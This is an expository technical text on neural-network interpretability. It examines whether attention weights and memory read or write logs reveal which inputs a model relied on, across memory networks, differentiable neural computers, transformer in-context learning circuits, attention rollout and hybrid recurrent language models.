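Attention weights can also show that a model is using a bad method. Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, trained three-hop end-to-end memory networks on stories that resemble a psychological test for young children. Sally knows where the milk is, and then someone moves it. In a true-belief story, she sees the move. In a false-belief story, she has already left the room. In a second-order false-belief story, she leaves but learns where the milk is now, and Anne doesn't know that she has learned this.

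Each story can come with either of two questions about beliefs. The table shows the correct answers, where "old" and "new" are the first and second places of the milk:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | new | old | new |
| Where does Sally think that Anne searches for the milk? | new | old | old |

The best network answered the question about Anne correctly but failed on the question about where Sally will look, even though the question about Anne should be harder because it concerns a belief about a belief. To find out why, Burns and colleagues averaged the read weights over all the stories of each type. The weights for the question about Sally were similar across story types, while those for the question about Anne varied and fell on sentences such as "Sally exited the kitchen".

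This suggested a shortcut for the question about Anne, which is to look for the word "exited". The word appears in both types of story where the answer is "old" and not in the type where it is "new", so a network can answer without tracking anyone's beliefs. The shortcut fails for the question about Sally, because the two types of story that contain the word have different answers.

Burns and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the correct answer to the question about Sally in false-belief stories to "new". The networks then answered that question correctly every time. This result fits their explanation, but the test is not very specific. According to the table, the change makes "new" the answer for all three types of story, so the networks no longer had to tell any stories apart. Changing the answer for second-order stories to "old" would have been more informative. The answers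 would then have followed the same pattern as those about Anne, and spotting "exited" would have been enough.

The attention weights led the researchers to the shortcut, but only when averaged over many stories and compared with the table of answers. The weights for a single question about Anne would have looked reassuring, because a person thinking about beliefs would also read the sentence about Sally leaving. The weights don't show whether the network used that sentence to work out what Sally knew or only responded to a word in it.

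### Linked pairs of images

Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), in *MEMO*, set out to remove such shortcuts. They point out that bAbI repeats patterns between training and test stories, which a network can exploit. In their own task, each memory slot holds a pair of images. One slot might hold a woman and a girl, and another the same girl and a man. The memory holds 16 such sets in 32 slots. The network then sees the woman and has to choose between the man, who is linked to her through the girl, and a person from another set.

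The sets are random and the test images are new, so nothing learned in training shows which images belong together. The wrong candidate is also in the memory, so a network can't succeed by choosing a familiar image. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a network can do much better only if it uses both pairs. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the network relied on both pairs, whatever its attention weights are.

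The end-to-end memory network answered 98% of the questions correctly when a single slot held both images, but only 61% when it had to link two slots. With chains of four images, it scored 47–49% on all the questions that required a link. Its good results on two-fact bAbI questions evidently didn't depend on a general ability to chain lookups. Banino and colleagues' own network, MEMO, scored 98% on the questions that required linking two slots and at least 97% on those with chains of four. MEMO keeps the items within a slot separate instead of adding up their vectors, and it determines how many hops to make.

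Banino and colleagues report MEMO's weights for one question. At the first hop, it read the slot with the equivalent of the woman and the girl. At the second, most of the weight was on the slot with the girl and the man, some was still on the first slot, and a little was on a slot with the wrong candidate. The third hop confirmed the choice. They interpret the second hop as giving suitable weight to everything the decision required. The weight on the wrong candidate could reflect a comparison between the two options or harmless interference. Deleting that slot would help distinguish these explanations.

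Another copy of MEMO took seven hops and was equally accurate. It spent the first two hops on the slot with the woman and the next three on the slot with the man, putting almost all the weight on one slot each time. Banino and colleagues describe this as a very different pattern and conclude that the network's procedure depends on the number of hops. For an auditor who only wants a list of evidence, the two records are more alike than this description suggests, because both contain the same two pairs in the same order.

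### The dispute over attention as explanation

Meanwhile, other researchers were debating attention in general. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on models that make a single soft read, using data that included film reviews, medical records, news articles and the first three bAbI tasks.

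The first test used two measures of each word's importance. The *gradient* measures how quickly the output changes when a word is changed slightly, and *leave-one-out* measures how much the output changes when that word alone is deleted. The table shows how closely the attention weights' ranking of the words matched each measure's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words |
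|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions before the attention step. The vector at each position can then contain information from the whole text, so weight on the position of "kitchen" isn't necessarily weight on the word "kitchen". Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the low agreement. The models in the last column process each word separately, and their weights agree much better with the gradient.

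Memory networks are closer to the models in the last column, because they encode each sentence on its own. Even the network of Pavez and colleagues, which encodes sentences with a recurrent network, mixes words only within a slot. But the high numbers in that column are partly a result of how Jain and Wallace calculated the gradient. They held the attention weights fixed, so the gradient measures only direct contributions. If each word has its own vector, its direct contribution to the read vector is proportional to its weight.

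Leave-one-out doesn't have this limitation, and it also agreed better with the attention weights when the model processed words separately, by about 0.375 on average. This result is more encouraging for memory networks, but the models had only one hop, so their attention couldn't influence later reads. The models that processed words separately were also much less accurate on the question-answering tasks.

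For the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". Another set of weights emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exceptions were records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the prediction and moving the weight away from them changed the output.

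Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement with other measures but disputed the argument from alternative weights. They objected that a trained part of the model computes the weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had set them by hand, separately for each text, without checking that the model could produce them. Bhardwaj and colleagues later made a similar objection to the claim that attention weights are not identifiable. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to one number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

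Their own experiments covered only tasks with two possible answers. They first forced the model to give every word the same weight. On two sets of news articles, F1 scores (out of 1) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Alternative weights prove little on such data, because attention hardly improves the model's performance there. On the diabetes records, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

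Wiegreffe and Pinter then took the weights from a trained model and imposed them on a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered that another model could use. They also showed that a full model can be trained to make similar predictions to the original with quite different weights, although those weights usually worked poorly in the simpler network. They concluded that attention can provide a *plausible* explanation, one that makes sense to people, but advised caution for anyone who wants a *faithful* account of how the model reached its prediction.

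The original paper's search for alternative weights changes the weights and leaves the text alone, while reliance is about what happens when the text changes. As in the four-slot example, two reads can return the same vector and still depend on different slots, so finding alternative weights doesn't show that the original ones were misleading. Jain and Wallace did show that the output alone isn't enough to tell which words the model attended to. Their comparison with leave-one-out tests much more directly whether weights indicate reliance. The weights agreed poorly with leave-one-out in recurrent models, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not contest that result.

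### Later tests on transformers

The argument was never clearly settled. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), doubts about attention weights helped push researchers toward experiments that switch off or alter parts of a model to see what changes.

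The experiment of this kind that comes closest to bAbI's two-fact questions is in *Retrieval from Within* (2026). It tests a language model that uses its own attention to select passages, on questions from the HotPotQA dataset that each require two passages. For 7,384 questions, the researchers removed each of 20 passages in turn and measured how much less probable the correct answer became. Passages with higher attention scores mattered more on average. But when the model had selected both of the passages it needed, the one with the higher score mattered more in only 47.3% of cases, no better than chance.

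One of the two passages contains the answer, and the other is a bridge that leads to it, like "John took the milk there". Removing the answer passage divided the answer's probability by about 420, while removing the bridge cut it by only about 15%. The model may have used the bridge when it was there but still been able to guess without it, from the question's wording, that the answer passage was the relevant one. The small drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attention overrated the bridges.

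The mismatch can be larger. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a transformer that solves a number theory problem from a sequence of numbers. The transformer's attention weights were highest at positions 11 and 13. In activation patching, however, position 31 had the largest effect, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Position 31 got less than 1% of the weight in the head that the paper reports. The weights correctly showed that prime-numbered positions mattered, but not which ones.

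*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model whose layers use weights to choose among the outputs of earlier layers. In one part of the model, the original word vectors had less than half the weight of the most heavily weighted source, but removing them did five times as much damage as removing that source. One possible reason is that a source with a small weight can still contribute more than the others if its values are large.

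In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly increased the attention weights that four language models gave to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". The weights rose by 16–24%, but the models' predictions did not consistently improve. The test was mild because it raised the average weight on these tokens only from about 1.1% to between 1.3% and 1.4%. They also ran the two Llama models with only two random seeds each. They say it is still contested whether attention explains behaviour.

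The most useful result for an auditor comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, whose method uses deletion tests to learn how far to trust each attention head. In one of their examples, a language model is given a report of an American football game and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head puts high weights on the three distances in the report, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would obscure the useful one. With one learned coefficient per head, the attention weights identified influential text about as well as methods that run many deletions for every answer, using a fraction of the computation.

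Attention weights therefore contain information about reliance, but finding out which weights to trust requires deletion tests on the same model. The method also shares the weaknesses of those tests. It will learn to give a low score to a passage that repeats information the model already has, even when the model attended heavily to it.

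## Memories the model writes itself: the differentiable neural computer and in-context learning

In the memory networks described so far, each slot holds a piece of the input, and reading the slot doesn't change it. A complete record of the reads is therefore a list of source text, though it doesn't show which of that text the answer relied on. Once a model can write to its memory, a slot may hold a conclusion the model reached earlier, and a record of the read doesn't show what that conclusion was based on. Search agents have the same problem when they save their own summaries as ordinary text.

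### Erasing and adding

The network in *Neural Turing Machines* has a memory of numbered slots and a *controller*, a neural network that receives the input one step at a time. At each step the controller makes soft reads, either by comparing a query with the contents of the slots or by shifting its read weights to neighbouring slots. To write, it produces a weight w(i) for each slot, an erase vector *e* and an add vector *a*. Each slot then changes as follows, with the multiplication done number by number:

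M_new(i) = M_old(i) × (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

Suppose a slot holds (4, 2) and the controller writes (0, 6) to it with a weight of 0.5 and an erase vector of (1, 1). The slot then holds (2, 4), the average of the old and new vectors.

An auditor with a log of every write could work out exactly how much of each add vector remains in a slot, because each later write shrinks the old contents by a known factor. This calculation follows from the equation but isn't in the paper. It wouldn't show which inputs an add vector came from, because the controller can compute the vector from anything it has received or read so far.

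In several cases in the experiments, the slots hold content that the network produced itself. In one task, the network sees a list of items, then one of them again, and has to output the item that came next. When it answers, its read weights fall on the slots that hold the right item, as if it had gone straight to them. The writes show how it found them. After each item, the network had written a compressed summary of that item to a separate slot. When the question arrives, it computes the same kind of summary for the item in the question, finds the matching slot, and shifts its weights one slot further on before it reads. The matching slot therefore gets almost no read weight, even though the network relied on it to find the answer.

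In a sorting task, the network receives 20 vectors, each with a priority, and has to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. It appears to choose where to write each vector according to its priority, and then reads the slots in sequence. All the sorting happens during the writes, so the read log contains only reads of neighbouring slots and no comparison of priorities.

In a third task, the network predicts the next bit in a random sequence of 200 bits, where each bit's probability depends on the previous five. Its memory slots seem to hold running counts of what followed each five-bit pattern. One read can then summarise many earlier observations, and deleting any one of them would change the prediction only slightly. These descriptions come mostly from looking at plots of the memory, not from changing its contents.

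### One Underground connection from input to answer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduces the *differentiable neural computer* (DNC), a successor with better memory management. The DNC keeps the erase-and-add write and the search by content, and adds a mechanism that finds unused slots. It also adds a table of links that records the order in which the network wrote to its slots, so the network can later retrieve a sequence in order. The vectors it reads become part of the controller's input at the next step, so anything it writes can depend on earlier reads.

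Graves and colleagues trained a DNC on random networks of connected points and tested it on a map of the London Underground. One of the 84 connections in the input is from Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road, eastbound on the Central line. It is possible to follow this fact all the way through one of their examples:

1. The network receives the connection as a triple (from, to, line) and writes it to a slot of its own. A simple decoder can recover the triple from the slot.
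2. The question gives a starting station, Victoria, and the lines to take for seven moves. The network writes these instructions to memory as well.
3. During the answer, one read head follows the links between writes to fetch the next instruction. The other searches by content for the matching connection.
4. Before the last move, the route has reached Oxford Circus. The network's query decodes to a triple with a blank destination, and the slot it finds contains the complete triple. The network answers "Tottenham Court Road".

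The question never mentions Oxford Circus, so the network computed that key, as with "John" in the milk story. Here the researchers could decode the query instead of guessing it from the order of the reads. The read log is also close to a list of sources, because each slot holds a single connection or instruction. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) describes analysing the network by visualising which locations it read to produce which answers, and that works well for this task.

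It works less well for their block puzzle. The network sees up to six numbered blocks on a small board and receives several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It is then told which goal to carry out. Its reads focus on the slots for that goal, so an auditor would probably list those constraints as the evidence for its first move. But Graves and colleagues could decode this move from memory just after the network had written the goal, many steps before it had to act. The decoder was right 89% of the time, compared with 17% for guesses based on how common each move was.

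They conclude that the network had written its decision to memory. The slots evidently contained more than a copy of the instructions, since the right move also depends on where the blocks are. But decoding the decision doesn't prove that the network later used it, because the network could have worked out the move again from the constraints. Replacing the slots' contents with those from an episode with a different plan would test this.

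On some tasks, the network also gets time to work on its memory without new input. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (2024) describes this *planning phase*, in which the network receives only zeros for a chosen number of steps. Anything it writes to a memory slot during these steps comes from its own computation, so the slot's new content doesn't correspond to any input step.

### Tracing reads back to the input

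La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, tried to turn the record of writes and reads into explanations. Their method tracks which slots the network writes to at each step of the input, then which slots it reads most strongly. It ranks the parts of the input by how often the network reads the slots it wrote to while processing them.

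The method required a simpler DNC. This version avoids overwriting slots, because a slot that holds information from several steps can't be traced to a single step. It also no longer feeds the read vectors back into the controller. The method therefore applies to a network without two of the features that make a DNC's memory hard to trace.

La Rosa and colleagues tested the ranking on four-sentence stories, where the network chooses between two endings. If the ranking is good, the network should often make the same choice when it sees only the top-ranked sentence. It did so 63.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a random sentence and 53.6% for the lowest-ranked one. They say this confirms that the ranking is reliable, but random guessing would match the original choice half the time, so the ranking is informative but weak. The result also depends on how many slots the method counts at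 each read. On development data, the top-ranked sentence reproduced 75.6% of choices when the method counted only the most strongly read slot, but 40.0% when it counted every slot above the median.

One example shows the difference between what the network reads and what it relies on. In the story, a woman meets a boy through an online game, and they talk every day, fall in love, and finally meet in person. The network gives the happy ending a probability of 89%.

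| Sentence changed | Share of the reading score | Probability of the happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| They meet in person | 39% | 61% |
| They talk and fall in love | 36% | 78% |
| Both of these | 75% | 37% |
| She meets a boy | 21% | 89% |

Changing the two highest-ranked sentences together reverses the choice. The sentence about meeting the boy accounts for a fifth of the score, but replacing it with "One day, she played another game" has no effect.

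Even in the simplified network, a slot written after a given word holds information from the controller's state, which carries traces of all earlier words. The network can also bypass its memory because the controller contributes directly to the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a partial remedy, switching off random parts of the controller's output so that the network has to use what it reads from memory. La Rosa and colleagues say it is hard to tell when the network ignores its memory and treat this as an open problem.

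*Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* (2019) visualises how networks with memory modules read and write while they reverse sequences and evaluate arithmetic expressions. The networks sort the input symbols into categories and use the memory differently depending on the category. These findings help explain a network's general procedure, but they don't identify the inputs behind a particular answer.

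### A memory inside the prompt

A transformer has no separate memory to write to, but its layers have a similar effect. It keeps a vector for every token, and each layer updates that vector by adding information from other tokens. Attention in the next layer then reads the updated vectors. In the upper layers, a token's vector is like a memory slot that the model has written to many times, so attention to the word "bar" may have little to do with the word itself.

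Gao and Gao (2026) give a detailed example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and a *circuit* is a set of components that carry out a computation together. Gao and Gao studied prompts in which each line has a short sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label. A complaint about cold soup might be labelled "bar", and a description of a lovely evening "foo". The last line has a new sentence but no label. If that sentence is about a place the speaker would not go back to, the model should continue with "bar". The meaning of the labels changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't have memorised it.

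The main experiments use Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, which are small language models with three or four billion parameters each. In Qwen, the process has two main stages:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads read from each label token back to the sentence before it, and write the sentence's class (such as "complaint") into the label token's vector.
2. In the upper layers, about ninety heads read from the final arrow. They compare the class of the new sentence with the classes stored at the label tokens, and copy the labels where the two match.

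The label token has become a slot whose key is the class of a sentence and whose value is the label. In the second stage, the heads attend to "bar" and don't need to attend to the sentence about the soup. An auditor who recorded only these heads' weights would see the labels but not the sentences that gave them meaning. The sentences do show up in the weights of the writing heads, but none of those heads accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them does no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

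### Separating the key from the value

To show that the class and the label play these different roles, Gao and Gao made pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. They then used activation patching to copy keys or values from one prompt into the other, and measured the effect on the *margin*, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A change of −2.87, for example, divides the odds of the correct label by about 18. The table shows the results for Qwen, including patches at the eight heads that read the label tokens most selectively.

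| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Patching only the values | Patching only the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The effect of changing the labels passes through the values, while the effect of changing a sentence passes through the keys. The label tokens stay the same when a sentence changes, so information about the sentence must have reached them in earlier layers.

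The eight heads account for only a fifth of the effect of changing a sentence. Gao and Gao attribute −2.35 of the −2.87 to the keys of the label tokens across layers 21–29, which would be much stronger evidence. But their table of effects gives the same number for patching keys and values together, so the result for the eight heads is a safer basis for the distinction. Their numbers for the other two models also come from patching keys and values together.

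The control replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by only 0.08, and the uncertainty interval included zero. So whether the model relied on the sentence about the soup depends on what replaces it. Another complaint makes almost no difference, while a compliment has a large effect. A deletion test would not distinguish between these two cases.

### Evidence that the label weights miss

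Other parts of the circuit make the list of labels even less complete. The model copies a label reliably only if some label in the prompt has appeared more than once. It gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. If no label repeats, the reading heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which serves as a place for unused attention. If other labels repeat, the model can retrieve even a label that appears only once. An example can therefore affect the answer by triggering retrieval, even when the model doesn't copy that example's label.

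Attention to a label can also lower that label's probability. About two dozen heads in Qwen do this to the most recent label, which offsets the reading heads' tendency to favour recent examples. Removing the two dozen heads nearly triples the margin. A large attention weight on a label in one of them is evidence that the model is suppressing that label, but it looks the same as a weight in a head that copies the label.

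Repeated examples dilute the weights as well. One of the reading heads puts 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there are six, and 0.19 when there are nine. Its total attention to them hardly changes, but the average weight per example falls from 0.03 to 0.021. A fixed threshold between these averages would include the examples in the shorter prompt and could exclude all of those in the longer one.

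Finally, labels that are real words bring in parametric knowledge. Gao and Gao gave the models sentences about animals and food labeled "animal" and "food", then swapped the labels. For this and similar tasks, Qwen's average margin was 5.40 with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that follows what the words mean. Nearly half of the margin with natural labels therefore did not depend on how the prompt used the labels, and most of that part lay outside the circuit.

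The circuit is also only a partial account. When Gao and Gao changed the class of a sentence and copied only the outputs of twenty reading heads from the new run, they recovered about 60% of the effect in Qwen. The equivalent heads accounted for all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. The study shows that even in a simple lookup, a model can attend to one token because of what it read at another. It covers only short sentences and at most a few classes, so it doesn't establish how a model uses long documents.

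### Attention rollout

An obvious remedy is to follow the attention back through the layers. If the arrow attends to a label and the label attended to a sentence, multiplying the two weights should give the sentence its share of the credit. This is the idea behind *attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed because tokens become increasingly mixed in higher layers. For each layer, they average the attention weights over all heads into a matrix W and compute

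A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The identity matrix I represents each token's existing vector, which a layer adds to instead of replacing. Rollout then multiplies all the layers' matrices together, which sums the contributions of every path from an input token to the output.

A simplified version of the labelling task has two layers and two examples, and treats each sentence as one token. In the first layer, each label attends to its own sentence, and the final arrow attends to the new sentence. In the second layer, the arrow puts a weight of 0.9 on label A, whose sentence has the same class as the new one, and 0.1 on label B. The second layer's attention gives the example sentences no credit, but rollout gives 0.225 each to label A and its sentence and 0.025 each to label B and its sentence. The new sentence and the arrow share the remaining 0.5.

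Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effects with the attention scores. In the last of the six layers, the rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. They also tried *attention flow*, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each token. Its correlation in the last layer was 0.70, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

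The improvement did not carry over to a larger model. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, rollout's correlation with the gradient was 0.13 on a sentence sentiment task, compared with 0.09 for ordinary weights. On the verb task, rollout's correlation with the gradient had been 0.54, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the drop.

Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout would be biased toward early tokens in models that write text from left to right, as today's chatbots do, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. *AtMan* (2023) applied an adapted version of rollout to such a model and measured how well it found the relevant text in a question-answering dataset. The adapted version had a mean average precision of 23.1 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which alters the attention to parts of the input and measures how the output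 changes.

Part of the problem is that rollout ignores the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same scores whichever answer the model favours, so it can't explain why the model chose "bar" over "foo". Rollout also uses no negative numbers, so heads that suppress a label count as support for it, and it leaves out the value vectors and everything the model computes between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

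Like the breakdown of a memory network's answer into direct contributions, rollout takes the weights as given. In the simplified labelling task, suppose that the sentences affect only the keys, as Gao and Gao's results suggest, and that the arrow attends only to the two labels. If sentence A is replaced with one of the other class, neither label matches the new sentence, and each gets a weight of 0.5. If sentence B is instead replaced with one of the same class as the new sentence, both labels match, and each again gets 0.5. The two changes have the same effect on what the arrow reads, but rollout gives sentence A nine times as much credit as sentence B.

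## Two-step lookup in hybrid language models

In a standard transformer, attention is the only way for one position in a text to receive information from another. A full record of the attention weights therefore covers every read, even if it doesn't show which reads mattered. Hybrid language models add a second way by replacing most of their attention layers with *recurrent* layers, which process the text in order and carry a running state from token to token.

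Hybrid language models combine attention layers with recurrent layers to reduce memory use and computation. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text's length and its computation grows with the square of that length. A recurrent layer's state stays the same size however long the text is. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies two typical hybrids. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, and a small version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H has 24 and 4. Such models often match or outperform models that use only attention.

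### A state that the model can search

In many hybrids the state is more than a summary, because the model can look things up in it. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the equations for Mamba-2, the type of recurrent layer in Nemotron-H:

m(t) = a(t) m(t−1) + B(t) x(t)ᵀ

y(t) = m(t)ᵀ C(t) = Σₛ [a(s+1) × … × a(t)] × (C(t) · B(s)) × x(s)

m(t), the state after token *t*, is a table of numbers. For each token, the layer writes a value x(t) under a key B(t) by multiplying every number in the key by every number in the value and adding the results to the table. The decay factor a(t) shrinks the table's existing contents. To read, the layer multiplies the table by a query C(t). The result, given in the second line, is a weighted sum of all the values written so far, with the most weight on values whose keys match the query.

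Suppose each fact is a single token and the decay factor is 0.9. Alice's key is (1, 0), Bob's key is (0.2, 1), "garden" is (1, 0) and "kitchen" is (0, 1). After "Alice is in the garden" and "Bob is in the kitchen", the table has the rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0, 1). A search with Alice's key returns (0.9, 0.2), which is mostly "garden" with some "kitchen" because the two keys overlap. The table would still hold only four numbers after a thousand facts.

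This resembles a soft read without the softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The facts also don't have separate slots, so nobody can remove Alice's location by emptying one.

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces this idea to a 1972 design by Teuvo Kohonen and describes an improvement called the delta rule. If Alice moves from the garden to the office, the simple rule adds "office" under her key but leaves a faded "garden" there. The delta rule writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory currently returns for that key. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer used in Qwen3.5, combines this correction with a decay factor, as *KDA+* (2026) explains.

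### Evidence that attention does the retrieving

The first experiments on hybrid models suggested that only attention retrieves anything. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all the attention heads in three hybrids and asked them to find a sentence hidden in irrelevant text. Accuracy fell to zero, and giving the models the text and question twice didn't help. With only about 15% of the heads left on, retrieval was still nearly perfect.

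Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid model Zamba2-7B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, dropped from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on knowledge tests that don't require choosing a letter stayed at about 70%. The model evidently still had its knowledge but could no longer find the right letter in the prompt.

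In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrid models read a text, then erased either the attention memory or the recurrent state before asking a question. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items in small dictionaries and lists. With only the recurrent state, their accuracy was zero. Instructions such as "answer only in French" showed the opposite pattern, and models with only the attention memory followed them about 1% of the time. When the attention memory came from one text and the recurrent state from another, at least 99% of answers took their value from the first text and their language from the second. The researchers conclude that the recurrent state does not work as an addressable memory for retrieval.

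The recurrent state contributes more on longer and more natural material. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about documents averaging 84,000 tokens. It answered 30.2% correctly in normal use, 20.2% when information from the document could reach the question only through attention, and 5.1% when it could reach the question only through the recurrent state. Without the recurrent route, the model kept 60% of its accuracy on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several.

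All of these experiments cut off part of the model, so the rest runs under conditions that did not occur in training. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this disruption may cause some of the lost accuracy. To study how hybrids answer questions that need two lookups, Kale and colleagues instead replace internal vectors with others that the same model produced on a similar prompt.

### A state moved between two stories

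Their running example is "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", with the question "Where is the ball?" It has the same form as the 2015 question about the milk, with Alice as the computed key. A model could get the answer "garden" by working out "Alice" and searching for her. It could also track the position of the relevant fact in the prompt, for example row 14, and read what is there. Both methods give the same answer in a single story.

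To separate them, Kale and colleagues use two stories. In the *donor* story, the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 says that she is in the office. The *recipient* story asks about a pen, and the correct answer is "bedroom". It also places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, with Bob's location in row 14. The researchers use activation patching to copy the internal vector at the donor's last token into the recipient's run. The place that gains most shows what the vector was carrying:

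| Content of the moved vector | Place that should gain |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | office |
| The position of the fact, row 14 | kitchen |
| The computed key, Alice | garden |
| None of these | hall, used as a baseline |

The recipient doesn't give a location for the ball's owner, so a vector carrying only the word "ball" would not lead the model to a location. The *key effect* is how much more the model's score for "garden" rises than its score for "hall", and the *answer effect* is the same comparison for "office". Both are differences in log-odds.

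Alice and the garden are illustrative examples. The actual prompts in this part of the study list 17 facts that link either arbitrary three-letter codes to each other and to numbers, or first names to friends and apartment numbers.

### The layer where the key becomes an answer

Starting the test at each layer in turn gives a profile of how the vector's content changes. Kale and colleagues made 23 profiles from twelve models: five hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, two that run attention and recurrence side by side in every layer, and five ordinary transformers. They profiled each model on two tasks, except for one hybrid that was too inaccurate on the second.

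Only four of Nemotron-H-8B's 52 layers use attention. The key effect builds up until the input of layer 40, the last attention layer. There it reaches 1.13, which means the moved vector triples the odds of "garden" relative to "hall". One layer later, the key effect has disappeared and the answer effect has jumped. At layer 40, the vector switches from mostly encoding whom to look for to mostly encoding where the ball is.

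In all 23 profiles, the key effect is largest at the input of the layer where the answer effect rises most. This match is notable because the answer usually forms over several layers. The largest rise coincided with the peak of the key effect in all nine model families, compared with about three expected if the rise fell on a random attention layer among those where the answer forms.

In Nemotron-H, the vector carries the fact's position as well as the key, and the position has about a third as much effect. When the researchers gave Alice a new location in the recipient and left the moved vector unchanged, the model ranked the new location first among seven candidates 86% of the time. When the key and the row pointed to different places, the model ranked the key's place first only 39% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, the key and the position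 had equal effects. A model that finds "garden" partly by row number would be more likely to make mistakes if someone reordered the facts.

### Who carries the key and who reads it

Layer 40 of Nemotron-H has 32 attention heads. Kale and colleagues picked eight of them using separate examples, then copied only the changes in those heads' outputs into an otherwise untouched recipient. This reproduced 98–104% of the effect of moving the whole vector, more than any random set of eight heads they tried. Holding all 32 heads at their original outputs removed the effect. The corresponding eight heads accounted for 93–96% of the effect in Nemotron 3 Nano, a newer hybrid, and 69–75% in IBM's hybrid Granite-H.

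The recurrent layers bring the key to these heads. To test this, the researchers took a run whose key was Alice and replaced the outputs of three recurrent layers with those from a run whose key was Bob. The model's ability to find Alice's place fell to about 10% of its original strength, compared with 72% when they replaced three other recurrent layers. The evidence that the first three layers specifically carry the new key is weaker, because replacing them raised Bob's lookup to 31% of full strength, while replacing the comparison layers raised it to 26%.

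In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found a similar division of labour in one-step lookups. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. They then replaced the output of one block of three recurrent layers with its output from a prompt that asked about a different word, and the model answered the other prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying only the block's recurrent states worked equally well.

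Switching the same block off left accuracy at 100%. The attention layer just after the block put only 0.06 of its weight on the right entry, down from 0.83, but later attention layers recovered the answer. A deletion test would therefore suggest that the block is irrelevant, although in normal operation it determines which entry the model looks up. Deletion tests have the same weakness with duplicated facts, except that here the duplicate is inside the model.

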